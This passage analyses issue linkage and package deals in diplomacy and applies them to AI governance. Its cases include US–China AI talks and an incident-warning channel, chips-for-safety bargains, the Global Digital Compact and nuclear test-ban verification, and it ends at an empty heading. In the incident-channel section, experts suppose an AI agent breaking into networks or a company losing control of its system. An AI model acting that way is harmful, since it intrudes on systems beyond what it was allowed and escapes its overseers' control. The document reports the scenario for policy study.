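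Berlin is the best example in the policy's favour. The Soviet Union wanted West Germany's parliament to ratify a 1970 treaty that accepted Europe's post-war borders. West Germany made ratification depend on a settlement that secured access to West Berlin. The four powers responsible for the city signed an agreement in September 1971, and the parliament approved the treaty the following May. Each side wanted something specific that the other could provide. However, West Germany, not the United States, controlled the main reward.

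The Moscow summit of May 1972 can support arguments both for and against linkage. Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours two weeks before the summit, but Soviet leaders still received him and signed the first strategic arms agreements. Supporters of linkage would say that the Soviets valued arms control and trade too much to risk them for an ally. Sceptics would point out that the Soviets had kept the issues apart, and that North Vietnam went on fighting.

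Congress then added emigration as another issue. The Jackson-Vanik amendment, part of a trade law that took effect in January 1975, made normal tariffs for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, especially for Soviet Jews. Moscow cancelled its 1972 trade agreement with the United States that month. Jewish emigration fell from around 35,000 in 1973 to around 13,000 in 1975. Kissinger had opposed the amendment because he preferred to raise emigration privately. Soviet leaders apparently wanted tariff cuts less than they wanted to avoid publicly accepting American terms on who could leave the country. Relations between the two governments were also worsening for other reasons, so the amendment may not explain the whole fall in emigration.

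Kissinger later wrote that linkage was sometimes a deliberate tactic and sometimes just a fact, because a great power's actions in one area affect how others treat it elsewhere. The second sense makes his policy hard to test, because any improvement in relations can then count as a success for linkage. Its record on specific bargains is mixed, but the Berlin agreement shows that linkage between rivals can work when the exchange is precise.

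### How AI joined the US–China trade talks

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Chinese side used the meeting to object to American technology restrictions, and no second round followed under President Biden. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its account of their meeting.

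Talks resumed after President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, promised a "protocol" that would, among other things, keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing suggested that discussing difficult subjects such as chip exports in separate meetings would improve the atmosphere.

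They seem to have done so, but AI stayed close to trade in other respects. Bessent leads Washington's overall relations with China, and he prepared the AI dialogue with Vice-Premier He Lifeng, also his counterpart in the trade talks, according to a Bloomberg report in Mint. Before the September summit, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI in May and that the chips Washington had licensed for China still weren't reaching it.

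The September summit in Washington produced the dialogue's first published terms, which appear alongside commercial commitments in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* describes the other contents, including more favourable tariffs on $30 billion of trade, Chinese purchases of at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028, and continuing work on shortages of rare earths (metals needed for many electronic products and weapons). China's list of eight outcomes ranged from tariffs to giant pandas, according to *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, an advertising supplement from Chinese state media in the Los Angeles Times.

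The coal purchases and the AI dialogue appear in the same document, but nothing published makes either depend on the other, so they aren't linked in the strict sense. Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026) presents Xi's argument for the AI talks on their own merits, which is that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. The leaders' broad aim of "strategic stability" connects the subjects loosely, so among Haas's types this is probably closest to fragmented linkage.

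### The incident channel

The main practical result in September was that the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Bessent had focused on the channel in the preparatory meetings, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each government would have to report.

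Three experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested which incidents the channel might handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country would be a likely trigger for using it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that anything affecting the control of nuclear weapons should reach the leaders quickly.

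The warning channel needs little linkage to other issues because both countries benefit from it. If an American company's agent gets into a Chinese power company's network, Washington wants Beijing to know that it wasn't an attack, and Beijing wants to know what is happening. But governments may still be tempted to stay silent, because a warning reveals that a company has lost control of its system and may also reveal to a rival which defences failed.

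Triolo pointed out that both governments would first have to make their own large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents to tell each other about, and probably on technical staff to run the channel. He thought the channel could stay useful when relations were tense, but only if the two sides could protect sensitive information. The staff could handle much of this work, but the threshold for sharing an incident is partly political because it determines how often each government has to disclose something embarrassing to the other.

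### The Shenzhen summit in November

On 10 November, Bessent set out more ambitious plans for the AI dialogue, alongside tariff cuts and investment talks. He expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing is the subject in the dialogue closest to an AI safety standard.

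Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. The new rule increased scrutiny of exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips, such as through rented computing power in data centres abroad. Mint reported that Bessent's Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) notes that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The commerce ministry also threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

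Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says Xi urged both countries to guard against AI safety risks and always keep AI under human control. It doesn't mention military decisions or the exchange of testing methods.

Trump's position that week was unclear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported his opposition to global rules on the day of the meeting, while Mint cited a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders wanted regulations. The two statements are compatible if the regulations he meant were national, but he may have been inconsistent.

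After returning home, Bessent described another result in an interview on 20 November. He said the presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would be broader than the 2024 understanding about nuclear weapons, but much less clear. In the same interview, Bessent said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. A drone's choice of one truck to hit is a military decision but probably not a major operation, so only his second statement would cover it.

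VOA reported the following week that the agreement didn't appear in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue, May | Bessent in an interview | Foreign ministry briefing confirms it |
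| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | In the White House fact sheet | In a government text with nearly the same wording |
| Calling AI "super intelligence", September | The fact sheet records agreement on the term | The corresponding text uses "AI" |
| Exchange of testing practices, November | Bessent's prepared speech, as an expectation | Not in the summit account |
| AI under human control, November | No matching written text found in the coverage | Xi's words in the summit account |
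| Humans in military decisions, November | Bessent in an interview | Not in the summit account |

The dialogue and the channel are the only points that both governments have put in writing. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes their September texts side by side, and the two differ slightly even on these points. Washington promised the next exchange by November 2026, while Beijing promised it in November. The military understanding could still be real, since leaders sometimes agree on things in private and Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it. But the claim rests on one official's description, and China hasn't publicly committed to his wording.

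Trade pressure continued after the summit. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before their trade truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Washington complained that China wasn't supplying rare earths as promised. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), on the investor website aktiencheck.de, relayed reports that AI regulation was on the agenda, that China would require export licences for certain robots from 29 December, and that controls on selected AI products might follow. If those controls do follow, each country will be restricting the other's access to AI technology while they discuss its safety.

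### Would the talks have done better with chips included?

Separating chips from AI safety may have been the only way to keep the talks going. China raised technology restrictions at the 2024 dialogue in Geneva, which stopped after one meeting. In November 2026, the new chip rule came three days before a summit, but Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety there. If chips had been on the AI agenda, Chinese negotiators could hardly have ignored the rule.

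However, the separation of agendas may not explain the difference. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted by The Straits Times, thought that China was courting Trump because it needed to stop further export controls and saw him as its best option. A government with that aim would avoid a public quarrel no matter how officials had divided the agenda. The Geneva dialogue also had little time to continue before Biden left office.

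The argument for including chips is that they could help win China's agreement to harder measures the talks have left out, such as joint testing of unreleased models. States can easily agree to an incident channel, or to a promise about human control that has no definition or means of checking it. Joint testing would be much harder for China to accept, because its developers would expose secrets to a rival. In the invented example, state B refuses testing when A offers nothing in return. Better chips are among the few things Washington controls that Beijing might value enough to accept that exposure. Chips also bear directly on AI safety, since any limit on training would probably require someone to count them.

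Whether a suitable exchange exists is less clear. Bessent told CNBC that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few because China was building its own chips. If technology access were worth only 1 to B instead of 5, B would lose 1 from the linked deal and refuse it. More advanced chips would be worth more to China, but the United States would also lose more by selling them. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so he would presumably regard selling those chips as a loss of safety.

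Suppose A loses 6 instead of 3 by granting access to the best chips. The linked deal then leaves A worse off by 2 and B better off by 3. B would have to add something that A values at more than 2 and that B loses less than 3 by providing. A reliable supply of rare earths might qualify. Such a three-part deal is possible in theory, but chips and rare earths are already part of a trade dispute in which each country uses its controls to resist the other's. A government may not want to use its leverage on AI safety when it expects to need it in January.

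Domestic politics would make the exchange even harder. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expected Democrats in the new Congress to press for stricter controls on high-end chips. An American president who traded those chips for access to Chinese test results would have to defend that concession but might have to keep the results secret. VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. If he is right, adding chips to the talks would have caused a dispute without producing a deeper deal.

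Neither government has publicly offered a deal that trades chips for safety commitments, so nobody knows whether the other would have accepted one. The evidence suggests that the two can agree on modest measures without such a deal. It gives little reason to expect them to agree to more demanding measures, such as letting outsiders test unreleased models, unless they get something in return.

Keeping chips off the agenda also hasn't protected the AI talks from the trade dispute. The same officials handle both, and the leaders discuss both at the same meetings. In July 2024, China suspended arms control talks with the United States over American weapons sales to Taiwan, and it could suspend the AI dialogue in the same way if the trade truce collapses in January. The dialogue is therefore exposed to one of the main risks of linkage without having used its main advantage. However, the connection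 to trade gives it regular attention from two presidents, which a separate meeting of AI specialists might not get.

A smaller exchange would avoid some of these problems. The United States could let approved Chinese companies rent a limited amount of computing power and make renewal depend on joint tests of the models they train with it. American officials could cut off access after a breach, which they can't do with chips already in China. Chinese companies might refuse to depend on computers that a rival can switch off, and testers would learn nothing about models trained elsewhere. Washington would also have to reverse part of the rule it issued on 16 November, which restricted this kind of remote access.

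## When many issues are settled in one package

In a package deal, states negotiate a text on many issues and must then accept or reject it as a whole. Trade negotiators call this a single undertaking, and the WTO sums up the rule as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". By contrast, trading rented computing power for joint tests would be a deal between two states on two issues.

The rule covers more than the final decision. Wolfe (2008) explains in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO* that members also negotiate all the subjects at the same time, and that the new rules take effect for all members at once.

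Side agreements let willing states adopt rules among themselves while the rest stay out. The Tokyo Round codes worked this way, and so do Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI growth at the Pax Silica summit in June 2026. A government that disliked the statement could decline to sign it. In a package, it would have had to weigh the statement against everything else in the text.

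### What a package adds to linkage

Suppose three states negotiate over three issues, again with invented payoffs.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| Issue 2 | 0 | +3 | −2 |
| Issue 3 | −2 | 0 | +3 |
| **All three** | **+1** | **+1** | **+1** |

Each issue alone has a loser who will reject it, and linking any two still leaves one state worse off. If the states combine issues 1 and 2, for example, A gains 3 and B gains 1, but C loses 2. Only the full package leaves everyone better off, because B concedes something to A, C to B, and A to C.

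This is why negotiators hold back early results. If issue 1 took effect first, A would already have what it wanted and would lose 2 by accepting the other two issues. B can foresee this, so it won't accept issue 1 until the rest is certain.

The circle also lets any one of the three states bring down the package. The risk is greatest when a state can get the part it values most without signing. If A were sure of getting its 3 from issue 1 whether or not it signed, it would refuse the package, which is worth only 1 to it.

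### The law of the sea

Wolfe sees the UN conference on the law of the sea, which ran from 1973 to 1982, as probably the closest parallel to a WTO package. More than 150 states took part. They agreed to seek consensus before voting, and from 1975 they worked from a single negotiating text instead of rival proposals.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gave coastal states control of fish and oil up to 200 nautical miles from shore. Naval powers gained the right to send ships and submarines through straits and aircraft over them. This mattered to them because the convention also widened territorial waters to 12 miles, which put more than 100 straits inside those waters. Developing countries gained a say over minerals on the deep seabed. An international authority would license mining there and run its own mining company, and private miners would have to sell that company their technology.

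The United States wanted the navigation rights in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea but not the mining rules. President Reagan objected to the compulsory technology transfer, the limits on production, and a procedure that could impose later amendments without American consent. The conference adopted the convention in April 1982 by 130 votes to 4, with the United States voting against. The text allowed no reservations on mining, so a state couldn't join without accepting the mining rules.

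Reagan found another way to get the parts of the convention he wanted. In March 1983 he announced that the United States would follow its rules on navigation and respect other countries' coastal zones if they respected American rights at sea. He also proclaimed an American 200-mile zone. Supporters of the convention complained that he was taking the benefits of a bargain he had rejected, but they had no practical way to keep the US Navy out of the straits, so the United States was in much the same position as state A.

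Most other industrial countries also stayed out. By November 1993, enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect a year later, but nearly all of them were developing countries. The seabed authority was about to open without the states that had the money and technology for mining.

Governments repaired the package in July 1994 with a second agreement that rewrote the mining rules, without having to reopen the rules on straits or fishing. The agreement removed the compulsory technology transfer and the production limits, and it ended states' duty to finance the authority's mining company. It also gave the main investors and consumers enough votes to block decisions, and reserved a council seat for the largest economy. States now read the convention and the 1994 agreement as one text, and the agreement prevails where they conflict.

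Developing countries gave up little by making these concessions because seabed mining, which many people had expected to start within years, still wasn't profitable. The 1994 agreement brought in most of the missing states, including Germany, Japan and Britain by 1997. The United States, which had objected most, signed the agreement, but the Senate has never approved it or the convention. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law, including for international waters.

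### Two trade rounds under the same rule

In the Uruguay Round, the most powerful members made it much harder to stay outside individual agreements. The declaration that launched the round in 1986 called the talks a single undertaking, though it allowed early agreements. According to the abstract of *Towards a more balanced approach to WTO negotiations*, the original purpose was to stop talks from advancing only on subjects that interested some countries. Patel (2003), in *Single Undertaking*, describes how the term came to mean, by the end of the round, that every member had to accept every result.

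Developing countries had resisted rules on intellectual property and investment. Wolfe explains that they accepted some in return for limits on what industrial countries could do in areas such as textiles and tropical products. Steinberg (2009), a former American trade lawyer, gives a harsher explanation in *The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations*. In 1991 the United States and the European Community agreed on a plan they called "the power play", which was to leave the original trade agreement of 1947 and sign a new one with the same substance. The old agreement obliged them to offer every member their best tariffs. Under the new one, they would owe those tariffs only to countries that accepted the whole package, so a country that refused risked losing guaranteed access to the world's two largest markets.

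Both explanations can be true. The concessions on textiles were real, but the threat also made refusal a worse option, one of the ways of using power that Krasner identified. Patel, writing for an organisation of developing countries, quotes the head of the UN's trade and development body warning that another single undertaking could leave one side with 90 per cent of the gains.

WTO members launched the Doha Round under the same rule in November 2001. They planned to finish by January 2005 but never completed the package. The table uses Wolfe's figures for the size and length of the rounds.

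| Round | Years | Participants | Use of the package rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 1964–67 | 62 | None | Finished |
| Tokyo | 1973–79 | 102 | Declared, but without effect on the outcome | Finished, with optional codes |
| Uruguay | 1986–93 | 123 | Applied to the whole result | Finished |
| Doha | From 2001 | 151 by 2008 | Declared at the start | No complete package |

The rule can't fully explain Doha's failure, because the Uruguay Round finished under it. Doha's agenda was also very broad. The WTO's *Ministerial Declaration* (2001) covers farming, services, industrial tariffs, intellectual property, the environment and several other subjects. Some members wouldn't move on services until they saw how far others would go on agriculture, and those others wanted to see movement on services first. Brazil's foreign minister, quoted by Wolfe, explained one impasse in 2007 by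 saying, "The exchange rate being asked was too high".

Steinberg points to changes in bargaining power. The United States and Europe had signed separate trade agreements that guaranteed dozens of countries favorable tariffs whatever happened at the WTO, so the threat that closed the Uruguay Round would no longer work on those countries. Developing countries had also learned to agree common positions on several issues at once. This made it harder for a rich country to break up their coalition by offering one member a concession on a single issue.

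Wolfe defended the package rule, known as the single undertaking, by pointing out that members had started separate talks on agriculture and services in 2000 and made no progress. The rule also gave small countries more influence, because larger ones couldn't finish the negotiations without them. Dee (2013) likewise argued that returning to the single undertaking was the best way to conclude the Doha round. But Third World Network reports that members had begun to move away from it after a meeting in 2011. After the 2015 ministerial meeting in Nairobi, Third World Resurgence described Doha's status as a single undertaking as "considerably diminished".

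Members have since reached smaller agreements, such as one on fisheries subsidies in 2022, but have not settled the main disputes over farm support and tariffs. Wolfe was probably right that dropping the rule wouldn't settle those disputes. The stronger complaint is that the rule delayed agreement on easier subjects until members could agree on harder ones.

### How trade facilitation got out

Trade facilitation means making customs procedures simpler and faster, for example by publishing the forms that importers need. *The WTO Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2018) notes that the World Customs Organization and two UN bodies had worked on trade facilitation for decades before WTO members took it up in 1996.

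The Doha declaration grouped customs with investment, competition and government procurement, and required "explicit consensus" for talks on any of them. WTO members failed to reach it in Cancún in 2003. They dropped the other three subjects from the round and began negotiating on customs in July 2004. Ministers adopted the Trade Facilitation Agreement in Bali in December 2013, the first worldwide trade agreement since the WTO opened.

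Hoekman (2014), in *The Bali Trade Facilitation Agreement and Rulemaking in the WTO*, shows why trade facilitation was easier to separate from the package. A country that speeds up its own ports gains even if no other country does, so most of the agreement doesn't pose a prisoner's dilemma. Developing countries could also choose when to carry out each duty and make some duties depend on outside help. Many provisions say only what members "should" do, about twice as many as in comparable WTO agreements by Hoekman's count.

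The same features make the agreement hard to enforce. A government that slowed its own ports to punish another country would mostly hurt its own traders. Critics also worried that aid would lead governments to expect payment for reforms that already benefit them, or to delay those reforms and use them as bargaining chips.

The agreement wasn't entirely separate, though, because ministers adopted it in Bali with other decisions, including temporary protection from legal challenge for developing countries' public food stocks. In July 2014 India blocked the legal text that would have brought the customs agreement into the WTO because it wanted more progress on food stocks. It didn't object to the agreement itself. Members adopted the legal text on 27 November 2014, according to the WTO, after India and the United States settled their dispute. The agreement took effect on 22 February 2017, according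 to the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's *Agreement on Trade Facilitation*. Where members decide by consensus, one of them can link two issues again after ministers have separated them.

A programme to train AI testers could be separable in the same way, because a country benefits from having its own testers whatever others do, but a limit on training frontier models couldn't be, because a state that limited its training alone would fall behind.

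### Peaceful nuclear technology in return for safeguards

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a package that gives different states different duties. The five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them for now, but must pursue disarmament talks in good faith. All other members promise not to acquire such weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and promises them help with it.

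Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The treaty's offer of civilian nuclear technology may explain little of this, since many states also had an ally's protection or feared sanctions, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

The technology also created risks. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Matthew Fuhrmann's "Spreading Temptation" (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. Nicholas Miller's "Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation" (2017) found that countries with energy programmes haven't been significantly more likely to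 acquire weapons, partly because such programmes make detection and sanctions more likely. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann counted many kinds of assistance while Miller studied energy programmes.

Nuclear suppliers didn't always withhold technology from countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They formed a group to restrict exports after India's 1974 nuclear test, but in 2008 they exempted India, which still hadn't joined the treaty. Suppliers also competed with one another. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* notes that American and Soviet commercial interests both tried to sell nuclear power technology to developing countries during the Cold War.

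### Would states accept safety duties for access to AI?

Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024), the best-known AI proposal on this model, contains three linked commitments. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and stop non-members from undermining the arrangement. An international body would write safety standards and check how members applied them. A member that broke the rules could lose access to advanced chips and models.

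*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI.

Applied to poorer states, the argument has three premises:

1. Poorer states want access to advanced AI enough to accept safety duties in return.
2. The states that control access can withhold it from those that refuse.
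3. Inspectors can check whether members carry out their duties.

If all three hold, a deal should be possible, and members should mostly keep to it.

**Poorer states want access.** Governments put capacity-building first in the UN consultations of 2026, which is good evidence for this. The United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) describes a February meeting where participants stressed finance, skills, data and computing power. But they also saw the main divide as between countries that can shape AI and countries that only consume what others build. Cheap access to an American chatbot would still leave a country a consumer. O'Keefe's broader list of possible benefits includes cash, computing power for running models, and help with adapting them. He also wants the recipients to say what they would find attractive.

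Governments at the February meeting said they didn't want to choose between development and human rights, or between innovation and safety. That makes a package plausible, and the premise that governments want access is well supported. But nobody asked them how many inspections they would accept for a given amount of computing power, so their willingness to accept inspections in return is almost untested.

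Open-weight models do the most to weaken the premise that access can be withheld, because developers can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Suppose the best closed model is worth 10 to a country and a free open-weight model is worth 8. Losing access to the closed model would leave the country only 2 worse off, so it will reject any duty with a burden greater than 2.

Chips are easier to withhold, but withholding them mainly limits training. A model with 100 billion parameters, compressed to four bits per parameter, takes up about 50 gigabytes, which fits on one 80-gigabyte AI chip. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations would take one such chip almost 800 years, or 3,200 of them about three months, at a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip. Export controls can plausibly stop a country from secretly buying thousands of advanced chips, but they can't stop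 a ministry from running a free model on a few.

Suppliers must also want to withhold access. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes an American rule that would have divided the world into three groups, with almost no restrictions for close allies, a ban for countries such as China and Russia, and limits for most others. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended stronger enforcement of export controls, but also wider access to American AI applications so that other countries would choose the United States as a partner. A supplier that wants customers will hesitate to turn them away over safety rules, especially when China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

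The premise applies better to a country that wants a very large data centre than to one that wants a useful model. CNAS suggested that the United States continue its data-centre partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with security safeguards. But both countries are rich, and the safeguards it described were partly meant to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power.

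**Inspectors can check the duties.** Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium. Even so, Iraq hid a weapons programme from them until 1991, because they mostly inspected sites Iraq had declared. Chips are the only comparable material for AI inspectors to measure. Inspectors might be able to confirm that a large data centre exists and, with better tools, determine what its chips are doing. They have little chance of checking what someone does on a private computer with a downloaded model, which may have had its safeguards removed.

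O'Keefe acknowledges much of this. He writes that nobody yet knows whether monitoring can work at an acceptable cost, and that governments may go easy on their own companies or build frontier models themselves. He also warns that a state could leave the agreement and keep the chips and models it had received. Remote access to them would reduce that risk, as it would in a deal with China.

The argument also needs a fourth premise, that the duties fall on the states that create the danger. Most poorer countries have far too little computing power to train a frontier model, so their promise not to train an unsafe one prevents little for now. Such promises mattered more in the nuclear treaty because many of its members could eventually have built a bomb. O'Keefe's plan partly meets this objection by requiring the leading AI states to regulate themselves and contribute to the benefits. But he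 leaves open whether China could join, and thinks a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan if China stayed out.

The bargain looks most realistic as conditional help with large computing projects, where suppliers can stop deliveries and inspectors can examine the facilities. It could keep countries from becoming havens for unsafe developers, which would matter more as AI training spread to more countries. In 2026, most poorer states would be more persuaded by an offer of money, staff training and computing power than by a threat to withhold models, but they would accept only modest duties in return. The United States and China would still have to take on the larger duties.

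### The Global Digital Compact

UN members have already agreed a much weaker package, the Global Digital Compact. They adopted it without a vote in September 2024, as part of a wider agreement called the Pact for the Future. The compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and AI, and isn't legally binding. The table shows roughly what each group obtained on AI and related issues. Governments didn't publish a list of their trades, so these entries are inferences.

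| Group | What it obtained | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | A scientific panel with regional balance, an equal seat in the UN Dialogue, promises of capacity-building | Voluntary funding, with no guaranteed amount |
| EU and similar states | Human rights commitments and a shared scientific assessment of AI | No binding safety rules |
| China | A larger UN role and attention to capacity-building | Human rights commitments and a role for non-governmental groups |
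| United States, under President Biden | No global regulator, and a continuing role for companies and civil society | New UN bodies on AI |

The Assembly set the terms of the panel and the Dialogue on 26 August 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel assesses evidence, and governments then discuss it in the Dialogue. The pairing is also a small bargain, since it gives the panel to states that want better evidence about risks and the Dialogue to states that want a voice.

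By the time the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members on 12 February 2026, the American government had changed. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the United States requested a recorded vote and opposed the panel as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly voted 117 to 2 in favour, with Paraguay joining the United States in opposition and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to an Associated Press report carried by the Inquirer. Of the Assembly's 193 members, 72 recorded no vote, so the margin overstates how many governments actively supported the panel.

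Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia nominated, accusing him of close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on all 40 members as one package, so Ukraine couldn't reject only him.

American opposition did less damage here than in the law of the sea. The seabed authority needed industrial countries' money and mining companies, while the panel can assess published research without American approval. The Assembly also decides by majority, so the United States had no veto. But the United States lost very little by voting no, because the panel's reports are public and the Compact gives members no exclusive benefit that others could take away.

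Developing countries have a similar problem, because they can't withhold much from a rich state that fails to pay for capacity-building. After the vote, China urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, while Britain stressed scientific rigour and independence. The panel has a three-year term, but the Dialogue has only one session left, in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Compact. If governments don't renew the Dialogue then, the panel will continue, but developing countries will lose the forum where they gained an equal seat.

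## Whether technical agreement leads to political agreement

The UN's scientific panel can keep publishing evidence about AI even if governments stop meeting to discuss it. The panel's supporters hope this evidence will help states reach an agreement, much as functionalists hoped that cooperation on practical tasks would lead to peace. The weaker version of this hope is that expert work makes an agreement possible, for example by showing how states could detect violations. The stronger version is that expert work brings the agreement about, because governments will agree once their experts do.

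In the restraint game, faster detection can make a promise of restraint hold, but only if the state prefers joint restraint to a joint race. Suppose a state gets 2 from either. It then keeps its promise only if 2 ≥ 4 − 2dᵏ, or dᵏ ≥ 1, where d is the discount factor and k is the number of periods before a breach is discovered. Because d is below 1, discovery would have to be instant, which no monitoring system can provide. Experts can therefore help governments that want a deal and fear cheating, but they can't use monitoring to win over a government that doesn't want the deal.

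### Seismologists and the nuclear test ban

In September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton nuclear explosion under Nevada. Its radioactive products stayed underground, so governments considering a ban on nuclear tests needed to know whether earthquake instruments could detect such explosions from far away. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that instruments had detected Rainier at most 400 km away, then raised the figure to 3,700 km after scientists protested. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) notes that even the new figure relied on a single recording from Alaska, which showed many signals of similar size within 24 hours.

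Experts from both Cold War blocs met in Geneva in July 1958 and discussed a network of up to 170 monitoring posts on land. The network would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion, leaving inspectors to check the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events a year and American experts about 100. These estimates implied totals of 200 and 1,000 such earthquakes a year, a fivefold disagreement on a scientific question. The lower estimate also suited the Soviet government, which didn't want foreign inspectors on its territory.

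Nobody built the monitoring network, and the dispute over inspections continued. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. By the late 1960s, seismologists could monitor underground tests to the standard governments had wanted in 1963. Governments nevertheless carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the treaty, which is strong evidence against the idea that political agreement follows from technical ability.

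After another expert meeting in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve nothing. They wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. In July 1976, the disarmament conference in Geneva created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify a global network of stations, the links between them and the centres that would analyse their data. American experts attended the first session, and Soviet experts had joined by the fourth.

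The group divided the data into two levels. For every signal, a station would report a few measurements, such as arrival time and strength. It would send the full recording, which was far larger, only on request. This suited the 1970s, when stations reported by telex. The group then ran worldwide trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995 to 2000. These mainly used natural earthquakes, so rival states could practise together without testing a bomb or accusing each other of testing one.

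The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held talks on a full ban on nuclear tests from 1977 to 1980 but reached no treaty. The negotiations that succeeded began only in January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and the United States and Russia had stopped testing. The group's third trial started while diplomats were still negotiating, and the treaty's seismic network follows the group's design. India blocked the text in Geneva, where the conference decided by consensus, so supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

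This history supports the weaker claim that technical agreement helps states reach political agreement but isn't enough by itself. According to ENN's *Seismology in the service of peace*, confidence that states could monitor the test-ban treaty reliably was crucial to concluding it. But the experts had worked for almost 18 years before a change in politics made the successful negotiations possible. The treaty also can't take effect until 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and after Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of the 44 ratifications were missing.

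The monitoring system works even though the treaty is not in force. A preparatory commission in Vienna is building it and promoting ratification, according to NTI's *CTBTO Preparatory Commission*. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. However, the commission can't inspect a suspected test site until the treaty is in force, so governments have the technical part of the system but not the on-site inspections they argued about in 1963.

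### The ozone treaty

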